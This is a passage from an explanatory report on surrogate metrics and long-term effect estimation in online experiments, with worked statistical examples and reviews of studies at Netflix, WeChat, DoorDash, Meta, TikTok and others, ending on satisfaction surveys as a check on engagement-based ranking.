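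### Confounding without a bypass

Even when the surrogates carry the entire effect of the treatment, the index can fail if an unmeasured trait influences both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. For example, people who like an app open it more often and are more likely to be using it a year later. Past data therefore make each visit look more valuable than it is, since part of the apparent benefit comes from liking the app.

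Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a minimal example:

S = T + U

Y = S + U

T is 1 for people who get the change and 0 for everyone else, and U is the hidden trait. The change raises the surrogate S by 1, which raises the outcome Y by 1, and it has no other effect on Y. But if the past data come from people who never got the change, T is 0 for all of them, so S equals U and Y equals 2S. An index fitted to those data predicts that Y rises by 2 for each unit of S, so it predicts an effect twice as large as the real one.

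With slightly different numbers, the predicted effect also has the wrong sign. Suppose each extra visit annoys people a little, so that Y = −0.5 × S + U. In the past data, S still equals U, so Y equals 0.5 × S and visits appear to improve the long-term outcome. If notifications then add one visit per person, the index predicts a gain of 0.5, but the true effect is a loss of 0.5.

More past data would not fix this either, because the correlation is real and the model estimates it correctly. The model can adjust only for traits the platform has recorded, such as age or previous use. Pandora's non-experimental estimates had the same weakness.

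### Why the narrow interval misleads

An estimate from a surrogate index usually has a much narrower confidence interval than a direct comparison of long-term outcomes, because it leaves out the variation in those outcomes that the surrogates and characteristics can't predict. Two people with the same early activity and characteristics get the same prediction, even if one leaves next month and the other stays for ten years.

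If the model explains a share R² of the variation in the outcome between people, and the past data are plentiful, then approximately:

standard error of the index = √R² × standard error of a direct comparison

When the model explains 10% of the variation in the outcome, the interval is about a third as wide as the direct one, as if the experiment had ten times as many people. Weaker surrogates therefore give narrower intervals. If nothing in the model predicted the outcome, everyone would get the same prediction, and the estimated effect would be exactly zero with no uncertainty.

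In the job-training test, the standard error was smallest with one quarter of data, when the estimate was furthest from the truth, and more than doubled as the estimate improved.

The standard confidence interval measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the assumptions were true, but doesn't account for the possibility that they are false. Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects that remained possible when they dropped either the surrogacy or the comparability assumption. With six quarters of data, the standard interval was about 4.9 to 7.3 points. Without surrogacy, the range was −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the data alone could not establish that the program helped. Without comparability, it was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

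These ranges allow for the worst possible violations, which are unlikely. A more useful approach is to decide how large an effect could plausibly bypass the surrogates and widen the estimate by that amount. If the news app's team believed the headlines could add or remove up to 0.10 active days this way, its prediction of +0.04 would become a range from −0.06 to +0.14, before allowing for chance. This range includes the true effect and shows that the headlines might do harm. But the team would have to base the 0.10 on judgment or other experiments.

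Chen used public data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers to measure how much false confidence a surrogate index can give. He hid some of the purchases at random and used early signals to estimate the campaign's effect on sales. The index had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time.

### Changes that stay in place

A person leaves a job-training program after a few months, but most product changes, such as a new feed ranking, keep affecting people until the company replaces them. An ordinary surrogate index is estimated from data on people who did not have the change, so it effectively predicts the effect of a change that stops when the test does.

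Suppose an app counts visits per fortnight, and a control user's next fortnight follows this rule:

next visits = 2 + 0.6 × current visits

Suppose that, without any change to the product, a user's visits each fortnight equal 2 plus 0.6 times their visits in the previous fortnight. Someone who starts at 5 visits then stays at 5. A new design puts people off slightly every fortnight, which lowers the 2 to 1.9. After a four-week test, the treatment group is down to 4.84 visits, a loss of 0.16. The ordinary index predicts week eight by applying the control rule for two more fortnights, which shrinks the loss to 0.06. If the design stays in place, the actual loss at week eight is 0.22.

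Huang and colleagues developed a method for this situation and tested it in their two WeChat experiments. They use what they call longitudinal surrogates, which are early outcomes that they measure repeatedly and predict forward in stages:

1. Use the experiment to learn how people's surrogates in one period predict their surrogates in a later one, separately for the treatment and control groups.
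2. Apply each group's rule repeatedly to predict its surrogates further into the future.
3. Predict the long-term outcome from the last set of predicted surrogates, again with separate models for each group.
4. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

In the example, this would apply the rule with 1.9 to the treatment group throughout and arrive at the correct loss of 0.22.

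The method still needs versions of the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. It assumes that past exposure to the change affects the future only through the current surrogates, although continued exposure can have its own effect. It also assumes that the relationships learned during the test still hold afterwards. If people lose trust only after two months, and nothing the platform records in the first month is an early sign of it, repeating the first month's pattern will not predict the loss.

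Both WeChat experiments ran long enough for Huang and colleagues to make predictions from the early data and compare them with later results. On average across the two experiments, their method reduced bias by 59.8% compared with two simpler approaches, one of which assumes that the effect stays constant, without increasing the mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and random error. However, this evidence comes from only two experiments on one platform. Predictions got worse as the researchers removed surrogates, though they describe the method as relatively robust to the choice of surrogates.

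The problem also occurs outside WeChat. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. It identifies continued exposure as a common reason surrogacy fails, and proposes predicting from the effects measured in past experiments instead.

### Correcting the index as outcomes arrive

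Sometimes a team has long-term outcomes for some users before it has to decide. Chen describes a streaming service that adds new users to a test over 12 weeks and wants to know the effect on 90-day retention. At a review in month four, about a third of the users have reached day 90, and the service has first-week activity data for everyone.

The team could compare only the users who have reached day 90, but that wastes the data on the rest. An ordinary surrogate index uses everyone's data but relies on surrogacy. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, using the known outcomes to correct the predictions:

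corrected effect = A + λ × (B − C)

- A is the measured effect among people whose outcomes are known.
- B is the predicted effect among everyone in the experiment.
- C is the predicted effect among people whose outcomes are known.

The weight λ controls how much the predictions count. Chen sets it to the value that minimizes the variance of the estimate. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the known outcomes.

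In the misleading headlines example, suppose some users' month-six activity is already known. Among these users, the measured effect is −0.05 days and the predicted effect is +0.05. Among all users, the predicted effect is +0.04. With λ at 1, the corrected effect is −0.05 + (0.04 − 0.05), or −0.06. The predictions are far too high, but this error appears in both predicted effects, so it cancels. The remaining −0.01 adjusts for the fact that the users with known outcomes happened to gain slightly more clicks than everyone else.

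This protection makes the estimate less precise. In Chen's simulations, with valid surrogates and between 5% and 20% of outcomes known, the ordinary index's typical error was 2.9 to 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate based on known outcomes alone. The typical error of prediction-powered inference was only 1.3 to 1.5 times smaller, though that is still a useful gain, roughly equivalent to doubling the number of known outcomes.

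Instead of assuming surrogacy, the method assumes that people whose outcomes are known are a random sample of everyone in the test. The earliest people to join may not be a random sample, since heavy users tend to show up first and the season can change. Chen found that the method fails if the treatment effect drifts while people are joining. The method also needs enough known outcomes in each group. In a sample of 30,000 users from a large advertising experiment, where purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

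A team can also compare the corrected estimate with the ordinary index. A difference larger than chance would produce is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the index is right. In the email data, the index was off by about a quarter, yet this check gave a warning in only 11% of Chen's random splits.

Chen measured this blind spot more precisely in simulations with 20% of outcomes known. With 10,000 users, the check usually missed violations in which 9% to 37% of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, although violations of that size made the index's confidence interval unreliable. With 100,000 users, the range was 3% to 16%. With more users, the check can detect smaller violations, but the index's interval also narrows, so smaller violations are enough to make it wrong. Chen therefore recommends prediction-powered inference as the main analysis when its conditions hold,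 with the ordinary index as a secondary check.

None of this helps when a team runs a two-week test to predict a change's effect on activity six months later, because no one in the test has reached month six when the team decides whether to launch. The predictions must then come entirely from past data, so the team has to rely on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions again. It can still launch the change based on the index and correct the estimate as outcomes arrive. But to measure the effect of a permanent change at month six, it has to withhold the change from some people until then.

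## Choosing and testing surrogates against past experiments

A platform that has run many long tests can use their results, instead of users' ordinary behaviour, to learn which early outcomes predict later ones. If changes that raised visits in the first fortnight usually raised activity six months later, visits are a promising surrogate. The past tests also show how much later activity to expect from each extra visit.

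An analyst plots each past test's effect on the long-term metric against its effect on the proxy and fits a line through the points. The analyst then predicts a new test's long-term effect by multiplying its effect on the proxy by the slope of the line.

Random assignment gives this method an advantage over an index fitted to individual users. In the earlier notification example, each extra visit lowers later activity by 0.5. An index fitted to users' records instead predicts a gain of 0.5, because people who like the app visit more. In a test, both groups contain about the same share of such people. If one test's notifications add one visit per person and another's add two, later activity falls by 0.5 and 1.0, and the line through the tests correctly slopes downward. Participants at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that platforms should learn surrogates from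 experiments whenever they can.

### Noise that looks like a relationship

The line can still mislead, because the analyst sees only estimated effects. Suppose a change does nothing, but chance puts a few extra keen users in the treatment group. Both visits and later activity will be higher in that group. In the next test, the control group may get the extra keen users, and both estimated effects will be too low. When the analyst plots many such tests, the points rise from left to right as if visits caused later activity.

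Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this with placebo tests. The analyst takes data from real tests and randomly reshuffles who counts as treated, so that no true effect remains. The estimated effects on the two metrics still correlate, on average as strongly as the metrics themselves do across users. If visits and later activity have a correlation of 0.4 among users, the estimated effects on them will have a correlation of about 0.4 across a thousand placebo tests.

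In real tests, the fitted slope is a mixture of the true relationship and this false one. With a single proxy:

fitted slope = w × slope of true effects + (1 − w) × slope across users

w = variance of true proxy effects / (variance of true proxy effects + variance due to noise)

In the notification example, the slope of the true effects is −0.5 and the slope across users is +0.5. If noise adds three times as much variance as the true effects, w is 0.25 and the fitted slope is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.5, or +0.25. The analyst would conclude that the company should send more notifications.

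Running ten thousand tests of the same size instead of a hundred would still give a fitted slope of +0.25, only with a narrower confidence interval. Larger tests would reduce the error in the slope itself. With 12 times as many users in each test, the noise variance falls to a quarter of the true variance, w rises to 0.8, and the fitted slope becomes −0.3, which at least has the right sign.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the general formula for a test that splits n users evenly between two groups:

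covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4 / n) × covariance across users

The last term is often large compared with the true effects in digital products, because most changes do so little.

### Removing the shared noise

The most direct correction is to estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Calculate the variance of the estimated proxy effects across tests, and their covariance with the estimated long-term effects. In the notification example, let these be 4 and 1.0.
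2. Use data on individual users to work out how much of each comes from noise. Here it is 3 of the variance and 1.5 of the covariance.
3. Subtract the noise and divide: (1.0 − 1.5) / (4 − 3) = −0.5, the correct slope.

This works well only if the noise estimate is accurate. Overestimating both noise terms by 10% would change the answer to (1.0 − 1.65) / (4 − 3.3), or about −0.93.

Splitting each experiment avoids the need to estimate the noise. The analyst randomly divides the experiment's users into halves A and B, each with its own treatment and control groups. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent. If the analyst takes the proxy effect from A and the long-term effect from B, an excess of keen users in A no longer raises both. The covariance between the two estimates then averages −0.5, with no contribution from noise.

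The analyst also has to divide by the covariance between the proxy effects in halves A and B. That covariance is 1, so the result is −0.5. An ordinary regression would instead divide by the variance of the proxy effects in A, which still contains noise, now 6 instead of 3 because each half has half the users. It would therefore give −0.5 / 7, or −0.07, which has the right sign but is far too small.

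Bibaut and colleagues extend this idea with a method called the jackknife. It pairs each user's own data with an effect estimated from everyone else in the same test, so no user's quirks affect both. The remaining bias shrinks as the total number of users across all tests grows, so adding tests now helps even if each one is small.

Economists know the same problem from instrumental variables. An instrument is something random that changes a cause, such as visits, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Assignment in a past test can serve as an instrument for visits. The standard procedure first uses assignment to predict visits and then relates later activity to the predicted visits. Bibaut and colleagues show that fitting the naive line through the tests is equivalent to this procedure, which is known to fail when instruments barely change the cause. They therefore use estimators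 designed for many such weak instruments. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Day and colleagues at Meta also use past experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-term effects in new tests.

Some teams use only the tests with the largest effects, where noise matters less, but an unusually large change may work differently from a typical one. Dropping noisy proxies makes the estimates more stable but may remove the one that would have detected harm.

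None of these corrections accounts for effects that bypass the proxy. If those effects are unrelated to the size of the proxy effects across tests, the corrected slope still measures the part that runs through the proxy, but predictions leave out the rest. For misleading headlines, the two would be related, since the headlines that add the most clicks probably reduce trust the most. The slope would then include the average loss of trust. It could predict well for another headline test, but it would underestimate the benefit of a faster page, which adds clicks without misleading anyone.

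Hartog and colleagues try to solve this by comparing a new test's daily effects from days 6 to 19 with those in DoorDash's past tests, then using only the most similar tests to predict the effect on day 55. To imitate real use, they trained the method on 50 to 140 earlier tests and used it to predict the effects in the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those of a method that predicts each group's average separately.

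However, their theory assumes tests so large that noise from individual users is negligible. In smaller tests, a chance excess of frequent customers could raise the estimates on both day 19 and day 55, making the predictions look more accurate than they were.

### Sensitivity and alignment

A useful proxy has to be sensitive, meaning its true effects are large relative to noise, and aligned, meaning its true effects follow those on the north-star metric. These qualities tend to conflict, because metrics that respond to almost every change often respond to unimportant ones too.

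Zito and colleagues developed an approach that looks for Pareto-optimal proxies, those for which no available alternative is both more sensitive and better aligned. A team using this approach still has to choose among those proxies. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the choice should depend on the size of the test, since a larger test can use a less sensitive but better aligned proxy.

Chou applies this to a Netflix program that wants to raise a metric he calls plays. Clicks come earlier and respond more, but they are less closely tied to long-term engagement. In 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, about 60% of the groups had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Instead of choosing between the metrics, Chou combines them:

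score = a × effect on clicks + (1 − a) × effect on plays

Chou chooses the weight a that maximizes the expected gain in plays from the changes the team launches. All of the weight goes on clicks when there are fewer than about 2 million users per group. At 5 million, the median size in the program, clicks get 52% and plays 48%. At 25 million, plays get about 90%. Chou also checked for shared noise by splitting the tests and found the noise had little effect on the relationship between clicks and plays.

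The combined score had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every sample size in the data. A team that had to use just one metric should have chosen clicks, even with 25 million users per group. So an imperfect proxy can lead to better decisions than the goal metric itself when that metric is too noisy.

The risk of relying on the proxy alone grows with the size of the test. In Chou's simulation, true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8. A change with no effect on the north star then has about a 28% chance of significantly raising the proxy with 1,000 users per group, and about a 45% chance with 20,000. The chance rises because the change does affect the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect that effect. An ordinary significance test of the north star has a 5% false positive rate at either size.

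### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest published check of a surrogate index on a platform also comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days, using 1,098 treatment groups from 200 tests of personalization algorithms.

They used an autosurrogate, the short-run version of the long-term metric itself. The model predicts a member's daily average over 63 days from the values on each of the first 14 days:

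predicted average = b₀ + b₁ × day 1 + b₂ × day 2 + … + b₁₄ × day 14

They fitted the weights either to the same members' data from before the test or to data from a similar test. The two versions gave closely matching results.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change with a significantly positive result, the index would have had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. In other words, for every 100 changes Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, it would have launched 65 based on the index, plus about 17 others. None of the changes selected using the index was significantly harmful at 63 days.

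Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed launches are worth accepting. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same gains, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%. This argument depends on the additional ideas being as good as the current ones and costing little to test. It also doesn't account for losses that appear after 63 days.

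The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. Predicting "no significant effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time.

It also conflicts with other figures in the paper. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, compared with 79% at 63 days. So at least 7.5% of the groups must have had a significant effect at 63 days but not on the index. That limits agreement to 92.5%, and mistaken launches based on the index would lower it further. Unless the percentages describe different sets of results, at least one must be wrong. Precision and recall are more informative, because they leave out the many tests in which neither the index nor the 63-day result was significant.

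The comparison is also easier than predicting a separate later outcome, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Suppose a change raises viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for the remaining seven weeks. The 63-day average is still up, by (14 × 1% − 49 × 0.2%) / 63, or about 0.07%. The later loss would have to exceed about 0.29% to make the average negative. The effect of a change could therefore reverse in the third week and the prediction would still count as correct.

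Shared noise also makes the index appear to agree more closely with the 63-day result. Both estimates come from the same members, so if the treatment group happens to contain more keen viewers, both will probably be too high. Comparing the index from one half of the members with the 63-day result from the other half would remove this shared noise.

None of the launches was significantly harmful, which is good evidence that the index rarely predicts a gain when the two-month result is a large loss. It is weaker evidence about small losses, which 63 days of data may also fail to detect, and about slower losses like those at Pandora, where the effect of extra advertisements took more than a year to level off. All 200 tests were of personalization algorithms, so the results may not apply to prices, notifications or advertising.

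### Nine trials with outcomes years later

Development economists have tested surrogate indices over much longer periods. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine randomized trials of programs such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The final outcomes came five to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, the researchers hid the later outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the predicted effect with the measured one.

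The index underestimated the benefit by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, roughly half the average measured effect of 0.105. All ten versions of the method, including simple regressions and machine learning models, were biased in the same direction. The estimates were also more precise than those from the real outcomes, with standard errors only 52% as large.

The model's accuracy in predicting individuals' outcomes had no clear relationship with its accuracy in estimating the treatment effect. This matters for platforms because a data science team can easily measure how well a model predicts which users will stay. A model may predict this well by identifying people who already like the service, without capturing anything about how a new feature will affect them.

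Bernard and colleagues also report that the index underestimated more when a trial's measured effect was larger. Noise could produce this pattern, although they take it as evidence that noise cannot. They calculate bias as the index's estimate minus the trial's estimate, so if chance makes the trial's estimate too high, the same error makes the measured effect larger and the measured bias more negative. The average underestimate does not depend on this pattern and is more reliable.

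The researchers suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true benefit. That may be sensible for these programs, because a program that helps children stay in school probably also improves social skills that the surveys missed, which would add to the measured benefit. On a platform, the missing effects can instead offset the measured ones, as when misleading headlines add clicks but reduce trust. The trials may also make the method look better than it is, because researchers are more likely to conduct a long follow-up when the early effects are strong and seem likely to last.

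### The Boston Globe's discounts

A surrogate index that estimates an effect inaccurately can still be useful if it leads to the right decision. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues used one to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper cut the price for about 1,000 randomly assigned subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers analysed them as part of a sample of about 45,000.

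Short-term revenue is a poor guide to who should get the discount. The discount costs the newspaper up to $15.52 per person upfront, but the newspaper recovers that money if the discount keeps someone at full price for three more weeks. The researchers built an index from six months of revenue and reading habits, such as how many sports or business articles each person opened. They used it to choose whom to target, and compared that choice with one based on actual revenue over 18 months.

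Targeting discounts based on the index did better than offering none, except when the index used only one month of data. Targeting them based on short-term revenue alone did no better than offering none.

The comparison with actual revenue is less conclusive. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two ways of targeting, but the one based on actual revenue did better in every estimate. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had low power. In a 2022 revision, Yang and colleagues wrote that the results rule out large losses from using the index.

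Targeting is also easier than measuring an effect, because an error loses money only if it gives the predicted gain the wrong sign. If a discount would earn the newspaper $40 from someone and the index predicts $10, the newspaper still makes the right choice.

After a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers, the researchers projected that their method would add $4 million to $5 million in revenue over three years. When they first published this projection, they had 18 months of data from the first experiment and less from the second, so it relied partly on the index's own predictions.

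### When the warning comes too late

Chen used data from two marketing experiments to test whether a team could tell when its index was wrong. The index predicted purchases from website visits. In the first, the email experiment described earlier, the index was off by about a quarter, and a check for errors rarely detected this.

The emails raised the share of customers who visited the website by 6.1 percentage points. About 6% of visitors bought something, so an index based on visits predicts an increase in purchases of about 0.37 points. The actual increase was 0.50 points. The index was too low because customers who got an email were also more likely to buy once they had visited (6.4%, against 5.4% in the control group).

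Chen found the same problem in an advertising experiment from the company Criteo, with almost 14 million users. The index missed nearly half of the advertisements' effect on purchases. The check compares the index with an estimate corrected using known outcomes, which were available for 20% of users. Chen drew random samples of different sizes to measure how large an experiment had to be before the check reliably detected the error.

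| Users in the sample | Index intervals that contained the full-data effect | Samples in which the check gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 million | 0% | 56% |
| 3 million | 0% | 100% |

The index's error stayed at 44% to 50% of the true effect as the number of users grew, so its interval narrowed around the wrong value. At 300,000 users, every interval missed the true effect, and almost four out of five samples produced no warning.

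Both datasets record visits and purchases over the same short period, so they don't test prediction over months. They show that an index can fail even when the outcome follows almost immediately. In both, the index underestimated a benefit, as in the development trials.

### Why past tests may not represent new ones

Correcting for noise gives a more accurate estimate of the relationship in past tests, but the next test may be different. Teams usually stop a test early when it is clearly doing harm, so the long tests that remain include many moderate successes and few serious failures. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms therefore have more evidence about how well their surrogates predict gains than about how well they predict losses. Using the same slope for both assumes that the relationship between surrogate and outcome is the same for losses as for gains.

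For example, past tests may have changed the number of notifications by no more than one a week, and each extra notification may have added a little long-term activity. The fitted line would predict ten times that gain from ten extra notifications a week, but many people might then turn notifications off. No past test would show this if teams had always stopped such tests after three days.

Teams also use judgment to decide which tests to continue, and may rely on information the surrogate leaves out. If a product manager keeps a test running because users praised the new feature in interviews, its long-term result may be better than expected from its early numbers. A surrogate fitted to such tests will be too optimistic about features that nobody praised.

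Mixing different classes of change also causes errors. Suppose each extra visit in ranking tests adds 0.8 active days later, because people came back after finding something they liked, while each extra visit in notification tests adds only 0.1. A slope fitted to an equal mix might be about 0.45, which is wrong for both. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of change, and that even a notification surrogate goes out of date as notifications change. At least one participant thought broader measures could work across classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing tests that affect users through the same mechanism, whatever part of the product they change.

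Using a surrogate as a target can also make it stop predicting the long-term outcome. In the workshop's example, a team finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. Suppose that in past tests each extra percentage point on day 7 went with half a point on day 60, because both rose when people found the app useful. The team now sends a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 rises by two points. The surrogate predicts a gain of one point on day 60. But day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, and the app is no more useful than before, so there may be no gain. The day-7 measurement is correct and the past relationship was real, but the prediction can fail because the team raised day-7 activity in a way that past tests did not include.

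This is hard to catch with historical data, which all come from before the team started aiming at the surrogate. The company has to run some new tests until the long-term outcome is known. A few can show whether the surrogate's predictions are holding up, but learning a new surrogate takes many more, at least as many as the early outcomes it combines. Choosing at random which tests to extend would also reduce the selection problem. But the company should not keep a clearly harmful change running just to balance its data, so evidence about serious losses will probably always be scarcer.

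### Simple autosurrogates or richer indices

The workshop participants generally preferred simple surrogates, often just the short-run effect on the long-term metric, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary. For example, if daily active users rise by 0.2% in the first week and past effects have typically doubled over time, the team predicts a long-term gain of 0.4%.

Managers can understand this calculation and adjust it when they know a test is unusual. If an index of 50 early outcomes goes up, the team may not be able to tell managers why. Participants said this erodes trust. They also found that elaborate indices often performed no better than simple ones. But they mostly judged performance by whether the short-run and long-run results had the same sign or significance, which is a fairly low standard when most effects keep their sign and many are too small to detect.

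This kind of autosurrogate can never predict a sign reversal if its conversion factor is positive. In Facebook's minimum integrity holdout, activity rose at first and later fell, but the autosurrogate would have predicted a lasting gain with any positive factor.

An autosurrogate also works poorly when the long-term metric has no useful short-term version. A one-week test can't measure monthly active users, and few people book a holiday in any given week. Participants also listed new products, radical redesigns, and services where short-term revenue gains reduce engagement. The *Boston Globe* discounts are similar, because short-term revenue included the cost of the discount but not most of its benefit.

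In these situations, a richer index is worth the added complexity. Adding just one or two inputs, such as the quick exits in the earlier headlines example, could let the index predict a loss even when activity rises, and managers could still follow the calculation.

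## Satisfaction surveys as a check on engagement

A surrogate index predicts later behaviour from earlier behaviour, so it cannot show whether people are glad they used the service. Someone may open an app every day for a year and regret most of the time spent there, yet every visit will count as a success. A platform can only learn about this regret by asking its users.

### Questions about one post and about the whole service

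Cunningham and colleagues distinguish item-level surveys, which cover a single piece of content, from user-level surveys, which cover a person's overall experience or attitudes. "Was this video worth your time?" is an item-level question. In a user-level survey, YouTube asked people to tick problems they had noticed on their home page that day, such as too many clickbait videos.

Survey answers about a specific item can clarify what a click or a like meant. If someone likes a picture of a singer at the Grammy Awards, the platform can't tell from the like alone whether the person likes the singer, the awards or the dress. The platform can also choose at random which views to ask about. Likes and reports, as with thumbs-up ratings in chatbots, come only from people who decide to press a button, and a small share of users often accounts for most of them.

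User-level surveys can pick up experiences that no single post reveals. Software that looks for harassment evaluates the message, but a message's effect may depend on who sent it and what else is happening in the recipient's life.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

Platforms get very few answers to item-level surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and people answer less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

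Platforms therefore train a model to predict how each person would answer about each video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the process for Facebook's short videos:

1. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Analysts weight the answers to correct for differences in who gets the question and who responds, then reduce them to yes or no.
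3. They train a small model to predict a yes. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes about the person and the video.
4. The ranking system uses the small model's output as one input to each video's score. Videos with a high predicted match move up a little, and those with a low one move down.

TikTok's version of the last step is a weighted sum, according to Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*:

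final score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + other scores

Each p is the predicted chance of a particular answer, such as "I don't like it", and each w is that answer's weight. The other scores cover likes, follows and similar actions. Suppose two videos have other scores totaling 2.0 and 1.9, and their predicted chances of "I don't like it" are 10% and 2%. With a weight of −3, the final scores are 2.0 − 0.30 = 1.70 and 1.9 − 0.06 = 1.84, so the second video now ranks higher.

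Predictions of survey answers are weak for any single video. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If predicted and actual answers follow a normal distribution, a model this accurate would pick the better of two random videos only 56% of the time. It can still improve a whole feed, because showing only the top tenth of videos by predicted answer would raise the average actual answer by about 0.35 standard deviations.

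Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that predicts survey answers well for cat videos may do poorly for politics. Meta reports that viewers confirmed 63.2% of the matches its model predicted, up from 48.3% with its earlier rules, but more than a third were still wrong.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys. But these were large companies, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes survey use in recommendations generally as "far from pervasive."

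### When the answers become the target

Once a platform ranks content by predicted survey answers, the survey is no longer an independent check. Meta tested its model on more than 10 million users and found that high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If the ratings came from the question the model had learned to predict, these results mainly show that the model worked as designed. Li and colleagues' seven-day test at Kuaishou has the same limitation. In the two parts of the app they tested, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and time on the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%.

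Results that were not used in training are more informative. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, although Yu and colleagues found both to be closely related to the survey answers. A long-term experiment on one upgrade to the model found a retention gain of only 0.01%.

In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small X that removes a post from the feed, then used surveys to judge the result. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Because the model had not learned from the survey answers, the higher ratings were real evidence of improvement. A platform that uses surveys in ranking could preserve this check by keeping at least one survey question out of its training data.

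The choice of question can also turn a survey into another measure of retention. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions on a large social media platform. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers across 18 countries. The researchers then measured how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether a person would return the next day.

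| Question added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Whether the person is likely to come back to the platform for similar posts | 83.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues built the last question into the ranking. A video moved up if the predicted chance of a "likely" answer was above 76% and down if it was below 38%. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and negative feedback fell by about 1.5%. They acknowledge that this does not show any longer-term value to users.

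The third question is clearly the best for predicting retention, but it may be the worst for checking whether retention is good for people, because someone who wants to quit an app but expects to fail can truthfully answer "very likely." The question about time well spent did not help predict who would return, so it may capture something retention leaves out.

### What surveys have detected

Surveys about individual posts have repeatedly shown that people do not always value popular posts. Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Facebook also asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. In a 2020 analysis, the posts that reached the most people got fewer "good" ratings and more "bad" ones than average.

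Using survey answers to rank posts can reduce harms that the survey doesn't cover. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question as an additional factor in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The test didn't measure what people believed, and it was too short to show whether publishers would adapt.

Meta's main user-level survey of bad experiences was TRIPS, short for "tracking reach of integrity problems survey." It asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation or impersonation in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram compared users who had its recent product changes with a holdout group. The share who reported bullying was no lower among users with the changes, but they described it as less severe, which a count of bullying incidents would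 not have shown.

Broader questions have been much less informative. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments between friends. The number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout. A survey of 100,000 people, which used a six-month holdout, found no difference in general well-being.

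Neither result suggested a problem with political posts, but in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote them. Questions about satisfaction with Facebook or with life are too general to isolate the effect of one kind of post.

Instagram's experiment with hiding like counts also produced different results for narrow and broad questions. Reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. According to an internal document from 2021, 35% of people left like counts hidden when that was the default, but only 0.72% hid them when they had to turn on the setting themselves.

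One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works." Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising teenagers' general well-being by a measurable amount is much harder.

### How many answers a test needs

Small changes in satisfaction are hard to detect because people's answers vary so much for other reasons. Chou's sample-size formula becomes simpler when the effect, d, is in standard deviations:

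answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points.

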